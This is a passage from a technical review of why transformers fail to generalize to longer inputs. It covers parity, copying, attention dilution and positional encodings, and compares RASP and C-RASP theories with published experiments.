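Failure on the graph task of finding one edge in a list can depend heavily on the training signal. When Altabaa and colleagues gave only the final answer as feedback, the models failed even on graphs with 8 nodes. The researchers then put the question before the list and labelled every edge as correct or incorrect. With these changes, models trained at a single size learned the task at every size except 128 nodes, where the best run reached 0.87. One of the 27 designs, trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes, was correct up to 256 nodes.

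The results for binary addition are less clear. In the first experiment, accuracy on larger sums was still improving with more data and differed widely between runs. In the second, the models trained on only 8,192 examples across five sizes, whereas Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 30 million sums to reach 100 digits. The failure on addition in the table is therefore evidence about training on little data, not about a limit of the architecture.

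Parity is the extreme case. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each string appears about 256 times in a training set of 65,536 examples. Altabaa and colleagues trained their five models on this set for eight epochs, and the models still got only 49.7% to 59.1% of the training examples right. They suspect an obstacle in optimization, because a transformer's weights can in principle represent the rule.

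But transformers can learn parity on short strings. Altabaa and colleagues stopped each of these runs after 2,048 training steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed up to 250,000 steps, with about 30 times as many example presentations in total, and their transformer learned parity on strings of up to 10 bits from final answers alone. It needed 549 examples when all lengths were equally common. At 20 bits it failed even with the largest training set. The table adds the pretrained models of Anil and colleagues for comparison.

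| Experiment | Starting point | Parity learned from final answers | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altabaa and colleagues | random weights, up to 2,048 steps | not reliably, even at 8 bits | failed |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | random weights, up to 250,000 steps | up to 10 bits | chance at twice the length |
| Anil and colleagues | pretrained language models, 20,000 steps | 10 to 21 bits | accuracy fell quickly |

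Depending on the training, transformers either never learn parity or learn it for shorter strings and fail on longer ones. More training and pretraining moved the point of failure to longer strings, but no transformer that learned from final answers in these experiments solved much longer ones.

### Where accuracy starts to fall

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on parity and on the Python programs started to fall almost as soon as the inputs were longer than those in training. Accuracy appears to fall smoothly as length increases, but a sharp limit can produce the same curve. For example, the parity shortcut that breaks at 23 ones loses accuracy only gradually as random strings get longer, because longer strings are more likely to contain that many ones.

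Anil and colleagues tested whether models could tell if the number of ones in a 30-bit string was odd or even, varying only the number of ones. Outside the training range of 10 to 20 ones, accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100%. The models tended to give one fixed answer for strings with far more ones than zeros and the other for strings with far fewer. A model that always answers "odd" above 20 ones is right for 21, wrong for 22 and right for 23. Its average accuracy there is no better than guessing, but a test that used only strings with 23 ones would measure its accuracy as 100%.

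Accuracy can also stay high as inputs grow by one measure of length but fall as they grow by another. Anil and colleagues trained a model with 255 million parameters on more varied programs of up to 16 lines and tested it on programs of up to 32. The number of lines mattered less than the longest chain of assignments leading to the final variable. The model did well on programs with more lines than any in training if this chain was no longer than in training, but it failed when the chain was longer. The result of a length test would therefore depend on whether it lengthened the chain or only added unrelated lines.

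Anil and colleagues trained models to write out the running parity of a string of bits before giving the answer. When the string was longer than any in training, even the first few steps were inaccurate, although the model had not yet reached the extra bits. Gradual error accumulation alone cannot explain this, because it would leave the first few steps as accurate as they are on a short string.

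Averages over a wide range of lengths hide all of this. The transformer's 52.0% on parity in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* covers lengths from 41 to 500. A model that was perfect up to 80 bits, twice its training length, and guessed on longer inputs would average only 54%. The score rules out success over most of the range, but it can hardly distinguish a model that fails at 41 bits from one that stays accurate up to 60.

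## Finding the cause of a failure

Accuracy can fall with length for several reasons that need different fixes, and the accuracy curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. The model may encounter positions it wasn't trained on, spread its attention over too many tokens, follow a shortcut, end its output at the wrong point, or have too few layers for the computation. It may also never have learned the task.

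A good first check is to train a fresh model directly on the longer inputs. If it succeeds, the architecture can learn the task at that length, and the original model failed because of what it learned from the short examples. If the fresh model also fails, length generalization isn't the main problem yet.

### Positions and distances outside the training range

Training leaves parts of some positional encodings untrained, such as learned vectors for positions beyond the training length. Moving short inputs to later positions tests for this. If the model adds 3-digit numbers correctly at the start of its window but not at position 500, the failure is caused by the position rather than the length of the sum.

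RoPE depends only on the distances between tokens, and moving the input doesn't change these, so it doesn't test RoPE. A model with RoPE can still learn a rule that only works for the distances it used in training. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy binary strings of 1 to 100 bits. Each example consisted of two marker tokens, the string, three more markers and the copy. To write each bit of the copy, the model needs the bit $n + 2$ tokens before the latest token, where $n$ is the length of the string. This distance is 7 tokens for 5 bits and 102 for 100 bits.

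When copying a 101-bit string, the bit to copy is 103 tokens back. Training examples did contain tokens that far apart, since a 100-bit example is 205 tokens long, but the bit to copy was never at that distance. With enough training on strings of varied composition, the models copied strings of up to 100 bits almost perfectly, but none of the four encodings that Wen and colleagues tried generalized to longer strings.

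Wen and colleagues changed only the position encoding and found evidence that it causes the failure. When they numbered tokens by row and column, so that the correct bit was always at the same column offset, one-layer models copied strings up to 1,000 times the training length. They also proved that two-layer models with RoPE can represent correct copying up to a length that depends on the size of the weights. The ordinary models could therefore have represented a solution for somewhat longer strings, but training didn't find it.

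The clearest sign that the position encoding caused a failure is a sudden drop in accuracy at a length that can be calculated from the encoding. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer model that records each token's distance from a marker as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. These remainders repeat every $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$ tokens, so distances of 1 and 5,006 are encoded identically. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, three such models exactly copied 98% of random strings at lengths between 2,008 and 5,000, but only 0.35% at 5,008.

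### Attention that spreads over more tokens

Suppose the right token has an attention score of $s + g$ and each of the other $n - 1$ tokens has a score of $s$. The softmax gives the right token a weight of

$$\frac{e^{s+g}}{e^{s+g} + (n-1)e^{s}} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

The weight depends only on the gap $g$ and the number of tokens $n$. With a gap of 5, the weight is 0.94 at $n = 10$, 0.60 at $n = 100$ and 0.13 at $n = 1{,}000$. The weight stays constant only if the gap grows by about 2.3 each time the input becomes ten times longer.

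The same expression appears in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022). They set a transformer's weights by hand so that it decides whether a string starts with a 1. The model was right on every string they tried, up to length 1,000, although its confidence fell towards 50%. The other tokens contribute nothing to its average, so even a faint signal from the first bit has the right sign. Spreading attention therefore doesn't always cause errors, but it does when the other tokens add enough noise to hide the signal or when later layers need a strong one.

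Transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on this task did have trouble with longer strings. Multiplying every attention score by $\log n$ fixed the problem. The gap becomes $g \log n$ and the weight becomes

$$\frac{n^{g}}{n^{g} + n - 1}$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, provided $g$ is greater than 1. This is a useful diagnostic experiment because it changes how sharply the model attends without changing which token has the highest score.

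A proof that spreading must eventually happen comes from Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. With a finite vocabulary, the input vectors come from a bounded set. Averaging cannot take them outside the range they span, and the feed-forward networks turn bounded inputs into bounded outputs, so the attention scores also stay within some fixed range, however long the input. If that range has width $\delta$, every weight $\alpha$ satisfies

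$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

All the weights therefore shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. The proof assumes that the head attends to the whole input and that nothing rescales the scores as the input grows, so it does not apply to heads with a limited window or heads that scale their scores by $\log n$.

Veličković and colleagues also showed the effect in a small model with one attention head, which they trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused cleanly on that item in sets of 16, but its attention weights became more equal as they kept doubling the set size.

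How soon this matters depends on $\delta$, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, this gap averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from 2024. A head with that gap can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. The largest gap was 14.8, which allows over 99%. So although the theorem holds for all of these heads, some can stay sharp at any input length the model is likely to be given.

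The right token may receive too little attention weight even though it has the highest score, or because another token scores higher. Measuring its weight doesn't distinguish these problems, but forcing all the weight onto the top-scoring token does. If accuracy recovers, the model was attending to the right token too weakly. Veličković and colleagues warn that this change can reduce accuracy, since the wrong item sometimes has the highest score on larger inputs.

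### What the 1/n limit does and does not rule out

Spreading attention limits how much a single symbol can affect the output, which matters for tasks that depend on every symbol. Hahn proved that, for an input of length $n$, changing any symbol except the last changes a transformer's final vector by at most a constant divided by $n$. Each attention weight is at most a constant over $n$, so the changed symbol adds only that much to any other position's average, and a fixed number of layers can only multiply the effect by a constant. A recurrent network has no such limit, since one flipped bit can change its whole hidden state.

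For parity, two strings that differ in one bit need opposite answers, but the model's final vectors for them become almost identical as the strings grow. Hahn concluded that the model's confidence on parity must fall to chance level, but he did not show that its answers must be wrong. Proving that the model must give wrong answers on a closely related task, evaluating logical formulas, would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

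Chiang and Cholak then built a two-layer transformer that gets parity right at every length. Its first layer averages the bits to find $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones, and uses this to mark position $k$. Its second layer compares the marks at odd and even positions. When $n$ is even, the final score is

$$(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^{2}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The sign is always right, but for 100 tokens and $c = 1$ the score is 0.00015, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. Even this weakness is avoidable. Most transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, and Chiang and Cholak showed that it can magnify the tiny score into a confident answer. Hahn's proof assumes that no step can magnify small differences without limit. His result therefore doesn't explain by itself why trained transformers fail on parity.

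### Copying by matching the last few tokens

Shortcuts produce different evidence, because they can fail without any change in length. In a common shortcut for copying, the model finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the source and writes whatever follows them there, instead of tracking its place in the string. Researchers call an attention circuit that does this an induction head.

Take the source string 011010 and a model that matches the last two bits:

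| Written so far | Last two bits | What follows 01 in the source | Correct next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 1 (first time), 0 (second time) | 1 |
| 01101 | 01 | 1 (first time), 0 (second time) | 0 |

The last two bits are the same in both rows, but the correct next bit differs, so no rule that uses only those two bits can copy this string. A rule that uses the last three bits would work here, but there are only eight three-bit patterns, so any string of 11 bits or more must repeat one of them. If different bits follow two occurrences of the same pattern, the three-bit rule fails too.

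Tests on random strings rarely reveal this shortcut. Fewer than one random 100-bit string in 600 contains the same 20-bit sequence twice, so a model that matched 20 bits would copy nearly all such strings correctly. But if 95% of the bits are ones, more than a third of 20-bit stretches consist entirely of ones. Consistent with this, transformers that Wen and colleagues trained on random strings of 1 to 100 bits copied random strings perfectly but did badly on strings with very unequal numbers of zeros and ones.

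Wen and colleagues also trained models on the unequal strings, which changed what the models learned. In a small RoPE model trained this way, some first-layer attention went to the markers around the string, which could help the model work out positions, and some went a fixed distance back, as in an induction head. On one 100-bit string that the model copied wrongly, the last layer attended to the right bits but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes position tracking with context matching. The attention maps fit that account but do not prove it, because a model may not use everything it attends to. The comparison between random and unequal strings is stronger evidence because it changes the pattern of the bits while keeping the range of training lengths the same.

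Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison with letters. They trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many repetitive ones, and tested them just below that limit. With RoPE, the models copied 97% of random strings exactly, 81% of strings made of runs averaging about 100 letters, and 26% of strings that repeated a single letter. All of these strings were the same length, so length cannot account for the difference. (The last figure is an average over three runs that varied widely.)

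There is a rival explanation for sudden failures in copying. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, start from the fact that a computer stores numbers with limited precision. If the model's vectors have $d$ entries of size at most $r$, and it cannot register differences smaller than $\varepsilon$, then prompts of $m$ tokens can lead to at most

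$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. Long enough outputs outnumber this, so the model cannot produce some of them from any prompt of that length.

This limit seems too loose to explain the copying failures above. With 512 entries, 1,000 distinguishable steps per entry and 26 letters, the formula rules nothing out until the output is about 1,100 times as long as the prompt, and a copy is shorter than its prompt. Meyer and colleagues also derive a threshold that applies at any prompt length, which could matter for very long copies. But the two-layer model of Guo and colleagues copied much longer strings than their six-layer models, even though it was half as wide and used coarser rounding in much of its arithmetic. In these experiments, then, how the model tracked position mattered more than its capacity.

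### Stopping too early or too late

A string that repeats one letter makes it easy to study stopping on its own, because the next letter is always the same. The model only has to emit the end token at the right point, which requires it to track how many letters it has written.

Guo and colleagues proved that rounding can make this impossible for some transformers, including NoPE. Their proof assumes that the computer adds up the softmax terms one at a time and rounds after each addition. With eight significant binary digits, for example, adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. After enough identical letters, one more no longer changes any sum in the layer, and the same then happens in the next layer. The model's prediction stops changing, so if the model correctly writes the last letter, it keeps writing that letter until its window is full.

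The proof does not cover RoPE, but the models with RoPE still did poorly on these strings, so rounding of this kind can't be the only cause. It is also unclear whether the proof extends to other ways of adding.

Researchers can test whether stopping is the problem by giving the model the correct output length and scoring it again, as Lake and Baroni did with their recurrent networks. If the tokens are then right, the model's only error was where it stopped. A model that writes wrong tokens before it stops has another fault as well.

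A model may also stop too early or too late because it has lost track of its position. Just beyond 5,005 letters, the two-layer models of Guo and colleagues copied almost no random strings correctly, but the three runs scored 73%, 91% and 3% on strings of one repeated letter. Confusing two positions that hold the same letter doesn't affect the copy, but confusing a letter with the end marker makes it too short or too long. The same fault in the position code therefore produces wrong letters in random strings and wrong lengths in repetitive ones.

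### Too few layers for the number of steps

Some tasks need more steps in sequence as the input grows, while the number of layers stays the same. The standard example is tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps. Instead of processing the swaps one by one, a layer could combine them in pairs, the next layer could combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 3 rounds for 8 swaps, 7 for 100 and 10 for 1,000, so the depth needed still grows, but slowly. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023), which Altabaa and colleagues mention, shows how shallow transformers can simulate step-by-step machines of this kind.

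Cleverer schemes probably cannot remove the need for more layers as inputs get longer. Altabaa and colleagues explain that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects at every length, unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different are the same. This limit applies to a single pass, so a scratchpad can get around it. The limit also does not rule out success up to a chosen maximum length, since Hahn notes that someone can build a transformer that is perfect up to any such length.

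If a model fails because it has too few layers, its accuracy should depend on the number of steps that build on each other, even when the number of tokens is constant. Anil and colleagues found this pattern in their Python programs. But a shortcut that only covers the chain lengths in training produces the same pattern. Training models with different numbers of layers on long chains can distinguish the two causes. The long chains should be enough to remove a shortcut at those lengths, whereas a model that is too shallow will also need more layers.

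Even then, a failure that grows with the number of steps may come from training. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Under five of the six that apply to two-hop retrieval, the task is feasible with a fixed number of layers, but their four-layer models learned it only on strings of 8 symbols. Another example is parity, which Chiang and Cholak solved with two layers even though it looks like a task that needs one step per bit.

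### Solutions that training does not find

Since a transformer that solves parity exists, something must keep training from reaching it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits that would change the answer if someone flipped them one at a time:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \bigl|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\bigr|$$

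Here $x$ runs over all strings of $n$ bits, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The string 01101 contains three ones, and flipping any of its five bits makes the number of ones even. Flipping any bit of any string changes its parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of $n$. For majority, a flip can change the output only when the vote is nearly tied. On strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for reporting the first bit.

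Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a function this sensitive to its input, its output must also be sensitive to its weights. If a transformer computes parity, a random change to its weights, however small, will substantially change its answers on long enough strings. This happens because the model has to magnify tiny differences to give opposite answers to nearly identical strings, and a slight change in the weights disrupts that magnification. The theorem does not predict this fragility for majority, because majority's average sensitivity grows more slowly than string length.

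Correct solutions for parity are therefore isolated points among the possible weights, which makes them hard to find. Even if training brings a model very close to weights that work at every length, the remaining error will still cause failures on long enough strings.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with this account. They trained transformers on four functions at input lengths from 4 to 30 and measured fragility, meaning how much the outputs changed when they perturbed the weights. Fragility rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority, the first bit and the mean it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. As models learned parity on 25 bits, their error dropped suddenly and their fragility jumped at the same time. When a model wrote the running parity after each bit, its fragility stayed low even at around 300 bits, because each step depends only on the previous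 answer and one new bit.

The theory is of limited use for diagnosis because it describes very long inputs, applies to transformers without a causal mask, and concerns how solutions are arranged rather than how training proceeds. Low sensitivity also does not guarantee success. In one task from Altabaa and colleagues, the input names two or three positions and the model must give the parity of the bits there. Models could learn to look up a named position or to compute the parity of a few fixed positions, but they failed to learn the two together. Only a few bits affect the answer, so sensitivity does not predict this failure.

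A poor score on the training examples is the sign that a model has failed to learn, as with the 8-bit parity models of Altabaa and colleagues. Longer training and feedback on intermediate answers are worth trying before attributing the failure to the task.

### Separating causes that occur together

A longer input usually has larger distances between tokens, more tokens competing for attention, more steps and more repeated patterns, any of which could cause a failure. Adding filler increases the distances and the number of tokens but not the number of steps. Replacing zeros with ones in a parity string changes the number of ones the model has to handle but not the positions. Neither test completely isolates a cause, but together they narrow down the possible causes.

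If a fix changes several things at once, its success doesn't identify the cause of the failure. A scratchpad for parity, for example, reduces the work per step, lowers the sensitivity of each step and changes which tokens the model must attend to, and any of these could explain why it helps. Changing only the attention scale or only the positional encoding is more informative.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | What else could produce it |
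|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs fail at late positions, or accuracy drops at a length set by the encoding | Positions or distances outside the training range | Change only the positional encoding | A shortcut that breaks at the same length |
| Adding irrelevant tokens lowers accuracy | Spreading attention | Multiply scores by $\log n$, and see whether the right token still scores highest | Larger distances |
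| Repetitive or unusual inputs fail at familiar lengths | Shortcut | Keep the length fixed and vary the pattern | Loss of position |
| The tokens are right but the output is too short or too long | Wrong stopping point | Supply the correct length and score again | Loss of position, rounding |
| Accuracy falls with the number of dependent steps at a fixed token count | Too few layers | Train on long chains with more layers | Shortcut, or a solution that training does not find |
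| Accuracy is near chance on the training examples | Failure to learn | Train longer and give intermediate answers | Too few layers |

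## Predicting from the task whether a transformer will generalize to longer inputs

Diagnosing a failure requires a trained model and long inputs with known answers. Judging the task before training anything would take less work. The most successful method so far is to ask whether a short program could solve the task at every length using only operations that transformers carry out easily. If such a program exists, a transformer is more likely to learn a rule that works on longer inputs.

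### RASP and the RASP-L conjecture

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. It can apply a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. It can also move information between positions, as attention does. Each position selects the positions that satisfy a yes-or-no rule and averages their values. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

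Zhou and colleagues (2023) considered RASP too permissive to predict what transformers learn. For example, a RASP program can divide a position number by two. A transformer can represent this operation for inputs of up to 20 tokens, but the position vectors it learns for this do not extend naturally to 50 tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version called RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"). All numbers in RASP-L are small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous position, but it can do no other arithmetic on positions.

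Their RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer with nearly perfect accuracy on its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can solve the task at every length.
- Simplicity: a short RASP-L program can express this solution.
- Diversity: no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives wrong answers on other inputs.

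These conditions are based on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a fixed-length task in which the model had to detect whether all 20 bits of a string were ones. The last five bits were always ones in the training strings, so a rule that ignored them would also have fitted the data. However, a RASP-L program can search the whole string for a zero in one line, and it would need extra code to skip five positions. The trained transformer classified every test string correctly, including those with a zero among the last five bits.

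For length generalization, they compared tasks for which they could write a short RASP-L program with tasks for which they could not.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | near perfect up to 150 numbers after training on up to 60 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol (the mode) | yes | perfect at 10 or more tokens beyond the training length |
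| Copying, no repeated symbols | yes | perfect at 50 symbols after training on up to 40 |
| Sorting | yes | strong at 50 numbers after training on up to 35 |
| Copying, only two symbols | no | failed |
| Addition | no | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens |

RASP-L's restrictions on positions explain much of this pattern. If no symbol repeats, a program can copy a string by matching the last symbol it wrote, as an induction head does. With only two symbols, it would have to track its place in the string and look up that exact position, which requires arithmetic on positions. Ordinary addition also requires this arithmetic, to find the matching digits of the two numbers. Carries are another difficulty, because they move from right to left while the model writes from left to right. Parity needs either a loop over the bits or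 a sum that can grow without limit, and RASP-L has neither.

The conjecture is harder to use for predicting failure. Not finding a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and Huang and colleagues point out that RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes proving this difficult. Checking the diversity condition is also impractical, because it would require finding the shortest program that fits a dataset. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture can't predict how far a model will generalize.

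### C-RASP: programs that count

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced in *Counting Like Transformers*, has a precise definition that makes proofs possible. It has only one way to move information between positions, the prefix count:

$$C(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : P(j)\,]$$

This count is the number of positions up to and including $i$ at which a condition $P$ holds. All other operations work at a single position, where a program can check the symbol, combine conditions with "and" and "not", add or subtract counts, and compare two counts. The program's answer is the value of the condition at the last position.

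Deciding whether a string contains more a's than b's takes two counts and a comparison:

$$A(i) = \#[\,j \le i : x_j = \text{a}\,], \qquad B(i) = \#[\,j \le i : x_j = \text{b}\,], \qquad \text{answer: } A(i) > B(i)$$

On the string abbaa, the program computes the following values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
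| $B$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $A > B$ | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The last column gives the correct answer, "yes". A transformer can run this program with attention that weights every token equally. This produces the fractions $A(i)/i$ and $B(i)/i$ instead of the counts, but dividing both counts by $i$ doesn't change which is larger.

A string with one kind of bracket is balanced if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the totals are equal at the end. Let $O(i)$ and $C(i)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. The program also counts the positions at which the closing brackets were ahead:

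$$V(i) = \#[\,j \le i : C(j) > O(j)\,], \qquad \text{answer: } V(i) = 0 \text{ and } O(i) = C(i)$$

The string)( shows why the program needs $V$:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| $O$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $V$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but $V$ is 1 because the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, so the program rejects the string. For (()), $O$ runs 1, 2, 2, 2 and $C$ runs 0, 0, 1, 2, so $V$ stays at 0 and the program accepts the string. Because $V$ counts the results of an earlier count, the corresponding transformer needs two layers. The program is the same at every length and nesting depth.

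### Why parity has no such program

Strings containing only ones are enough to show that C-RASP can't express parity. At position $i$ of such a string, the count of ones is $i$ and the count of zeros is 0. Adding and subtracting these counts and constants gives linear functions of $i$, such as $2i - 3$. The graphs of two different linear functions cross at most once, so a comparison between them eventually stays true or stays false. From then on, the number of positions where it holds is also a linear function of $i$. Every condition in the program therefore eventually stops changing, even if it depends on counts of earlier results. But the correct answer for parity changes with every additional one.

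A program can still handle a limited number of ones by checking whether the count equals 1, 3, 5 and so on, but it needs another check for every two additional ones. Anil and colleagues suspected that their models used this kind of shortcut with fixed thresholds.

Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP so that programs can use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even, and can look back a fixed number of places. The extended version can decide whether a string of a's has even length, which basic C-RASP cannot. They proved that it still can't compute parity when zeros can occur anywhere, because the number of ones before a given one can't then be determined from its position.

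### A guarantee for an idealized learner

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task with a program in this extended version. For each window size $n$, let $U_n$ be the set of transformers that match the target function $f$ on all inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens. Let $r_n$ be the lowest complexity that transformers in this set reach or approach. The learner picks one of them, $T_n$, whose complexity $\mathcal{R}(T_n)$ is almost that low:

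$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) - r_n \le \frac{1}{n}$$

The complexity $\mathcal{R}$ increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty on attention scores that depend on position, to discourage accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training. It does not depend on the width of the vectors.

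If $f$ has a program, there is a length $N_0$ such that

$$T_n(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } n > N_0 \text{ and all inputs } x \text{ with } |x| \le n$$

Once the context window is large enough, fitting all inputs up to half its size guarantees correct answers up to its full size. For programs in basic C-RASP, the guarantee also holds for transformers without positional encodings (NoPE).

The proof works by elimination. If $f$ has a program, the learner never needs more than a certain complexity, and there are only finitely many different algorithms below that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, which rules it out once the training data cover that length. After the last one has gone, only correct algorithms remain. (The theorem doesn't give a value for $N_0$, so how long the training inputs must be is a separate question.)

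Unlike this learner, ordinary training uses only a sample of the short inputs. It also adjusts the weights step by step to reduce prediction error, so it may find a complicated solution or fail to fit the data, as with 8-bit parity. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the position penalty small in wide models, but this makes only one part of $\mathcal{R}$ more realistic. Their theorem also covers only NoPE and learned position vectors, while many current models use RoPE.

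The theorem also does not rule out that a model generalizes from $n/2$ to $n$ tokens on a task without a program. Huang and colleagues do prove that the learner fails on some tasks if the test inputs can be long enough compared with the training inputs. Their proof covers tasks outside a class that contains every task with a program and may also contain some without one, so lacking a program does not by itself guarantee failure.

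They also provide a quick way to recognize many tasks that have no program. If a task has a program and an input of $2N$ tokens is split into halves, $C \log N$ bits of information about the first half are enough to process the second, where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $N$. This is roughly enough to store a fixed number of counts. For 1,000 tokens, a count takes about 10 bits, but an arbitrary binary string takes 1,000. Copying arbitrary strings therefore has no program, and neither does adding two numbers of any length. The check can only rule tasks out, since parity requires just one bit from the first half but has no program either.

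### Experiments on formal languages

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages from *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. Standard measures of regular-language complexity and measures from circuit complexity predicted the results much less well.

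One of the failures is on a language whose strings consist of the letters a, b and e. A string belongs to the language if its last letter other than e is a b. A person reading from left to right only has to remember whether a or b appeared most recently. But the string can end in any number of e's, so looking back a fixed number of places isn't enough, and the total counts of a's and b's don't show which came last.

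The results on the algorithmic tasks also agreed with the theory. Copying was easy without repeated symbols and difficult with them, as Zhou and colleagues had found. Transformers generalized on a new task that interleaves several majority votes, which can be solved by a program that uses repeating positions.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of 50 tokens or fewer, but they chose the model size and training settings by looking for a combination that worked well on inputs of up to 100 tokens. The test was therefore not completely independent of longer inputs. The results show that a model with suitable size and settings can generalize on these languages, but not that a model trained without this selection will.

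### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. For each of 16 tasks, they checked whether each theory correctly predicted if any of their 135 runs would generalize from size 32 to size 256.

| Theory | Tasks that count as easy | Correct predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | a program with prefix counts can solve them | 13 |
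| Star-free | a causal transformer can solve them with each head attending to exactly one token | 10 |
| AC⁰ | circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can solve them | 8 |
| TC⁰ | the same circuits can solve them with added gates that compare a sum with a threshold | 8 |
| MPC | many machines with small memories can solve them in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 8 |
| BAPO | the later part of the input needs only a fixed amount of information from the earlier part | 8 |
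| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input | 5 (applies to only 6) |

C-RASP best predicted whether the transformers would generalize to longer inputs, but they failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure every time would be right on 10. C-RASP did better than this because it correctly predicted five of the six successes, including majority. Theories in which each head attends to a single token predict that majority is hard, since such a head can't average over the whole string.

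The success on Dyck-1 without a depth limit is the most specific evidence for C-RASP. The one successful run had no positional encoding, which Altabaa and colleagues connect to the fact that the counting program doesn't need any either.

Many of the correct predictions of failure are weak evidence about length generalization. Models trained directly on a single size couldn't learn six of the tasks (parity, two-hop and three-hop retrieval, finding an edge in a graph, and two versions of finding a path) beyond size 8, so they had no general rule to carry over to longer inputs. C-RASP predicted failure on all six. On the other ten tasks, it was right seven times, while Star-free, TC⁰, MPC and BAPO were each right six times. The evidence for C-RASP is therefore much weaker than its total of 13 correct predictions suggests.

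C-RASP has no fixed-size program for finding an edge, which suggests that transformers will fail to generalize to longer inputs on this task. They did fail, but probably because of training rather than the lack of a program, since one design generalized once it had feedback on every edge.

### Where C-RASP is wrong

One of C-RASP's three wrong predictions was failure on one-hop retrieval, where the model must find the symbol that followed the previous occurrence of the input's last symbol. Altabaa and colleagues proved that basic C-RASP has no program for this task, but 5 of their 27 designs generalized.

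They attribute the error to the way a prefix count treats all positions that meet its condition equally, whereas real attention can adapt its weights to the query token. The difference is large when there are many possible items to look up. They prove that finding one of $2^m$ stored items takes a C-RASP program on the order of $2^m/m$ counting operations, while one ordinary attention head can do it with vectors of $m + 2$ entries. For about a million items ($m = 20$), the program needs roughly 50,000 operations and the attention head needs vectors of 22 entries.

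This explanation fits the one-hop test less well, because the test used only four symbols and a program could handle each one separately. Huang and colleagues show that their extended C-RASP can solve versions of this task in which the answer depends on how often each symbol followed the current one. Finding the most recent occurrence is harder, because a total count doesn't include the order of events.

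In random strings, though, the most recent occurrence is almost always within 20 places. A program that looks back only 20 places would easily pass the test, and extended C-RASP can express such a program. The designs that passed used relative positional encodings, which represent the distance between tokens and would suit this solution. These transformers may therefore have learned to solve typical cases without learning to retrieve from any distance. A test that always placed the matching symbol far back would help to distinguish the two.

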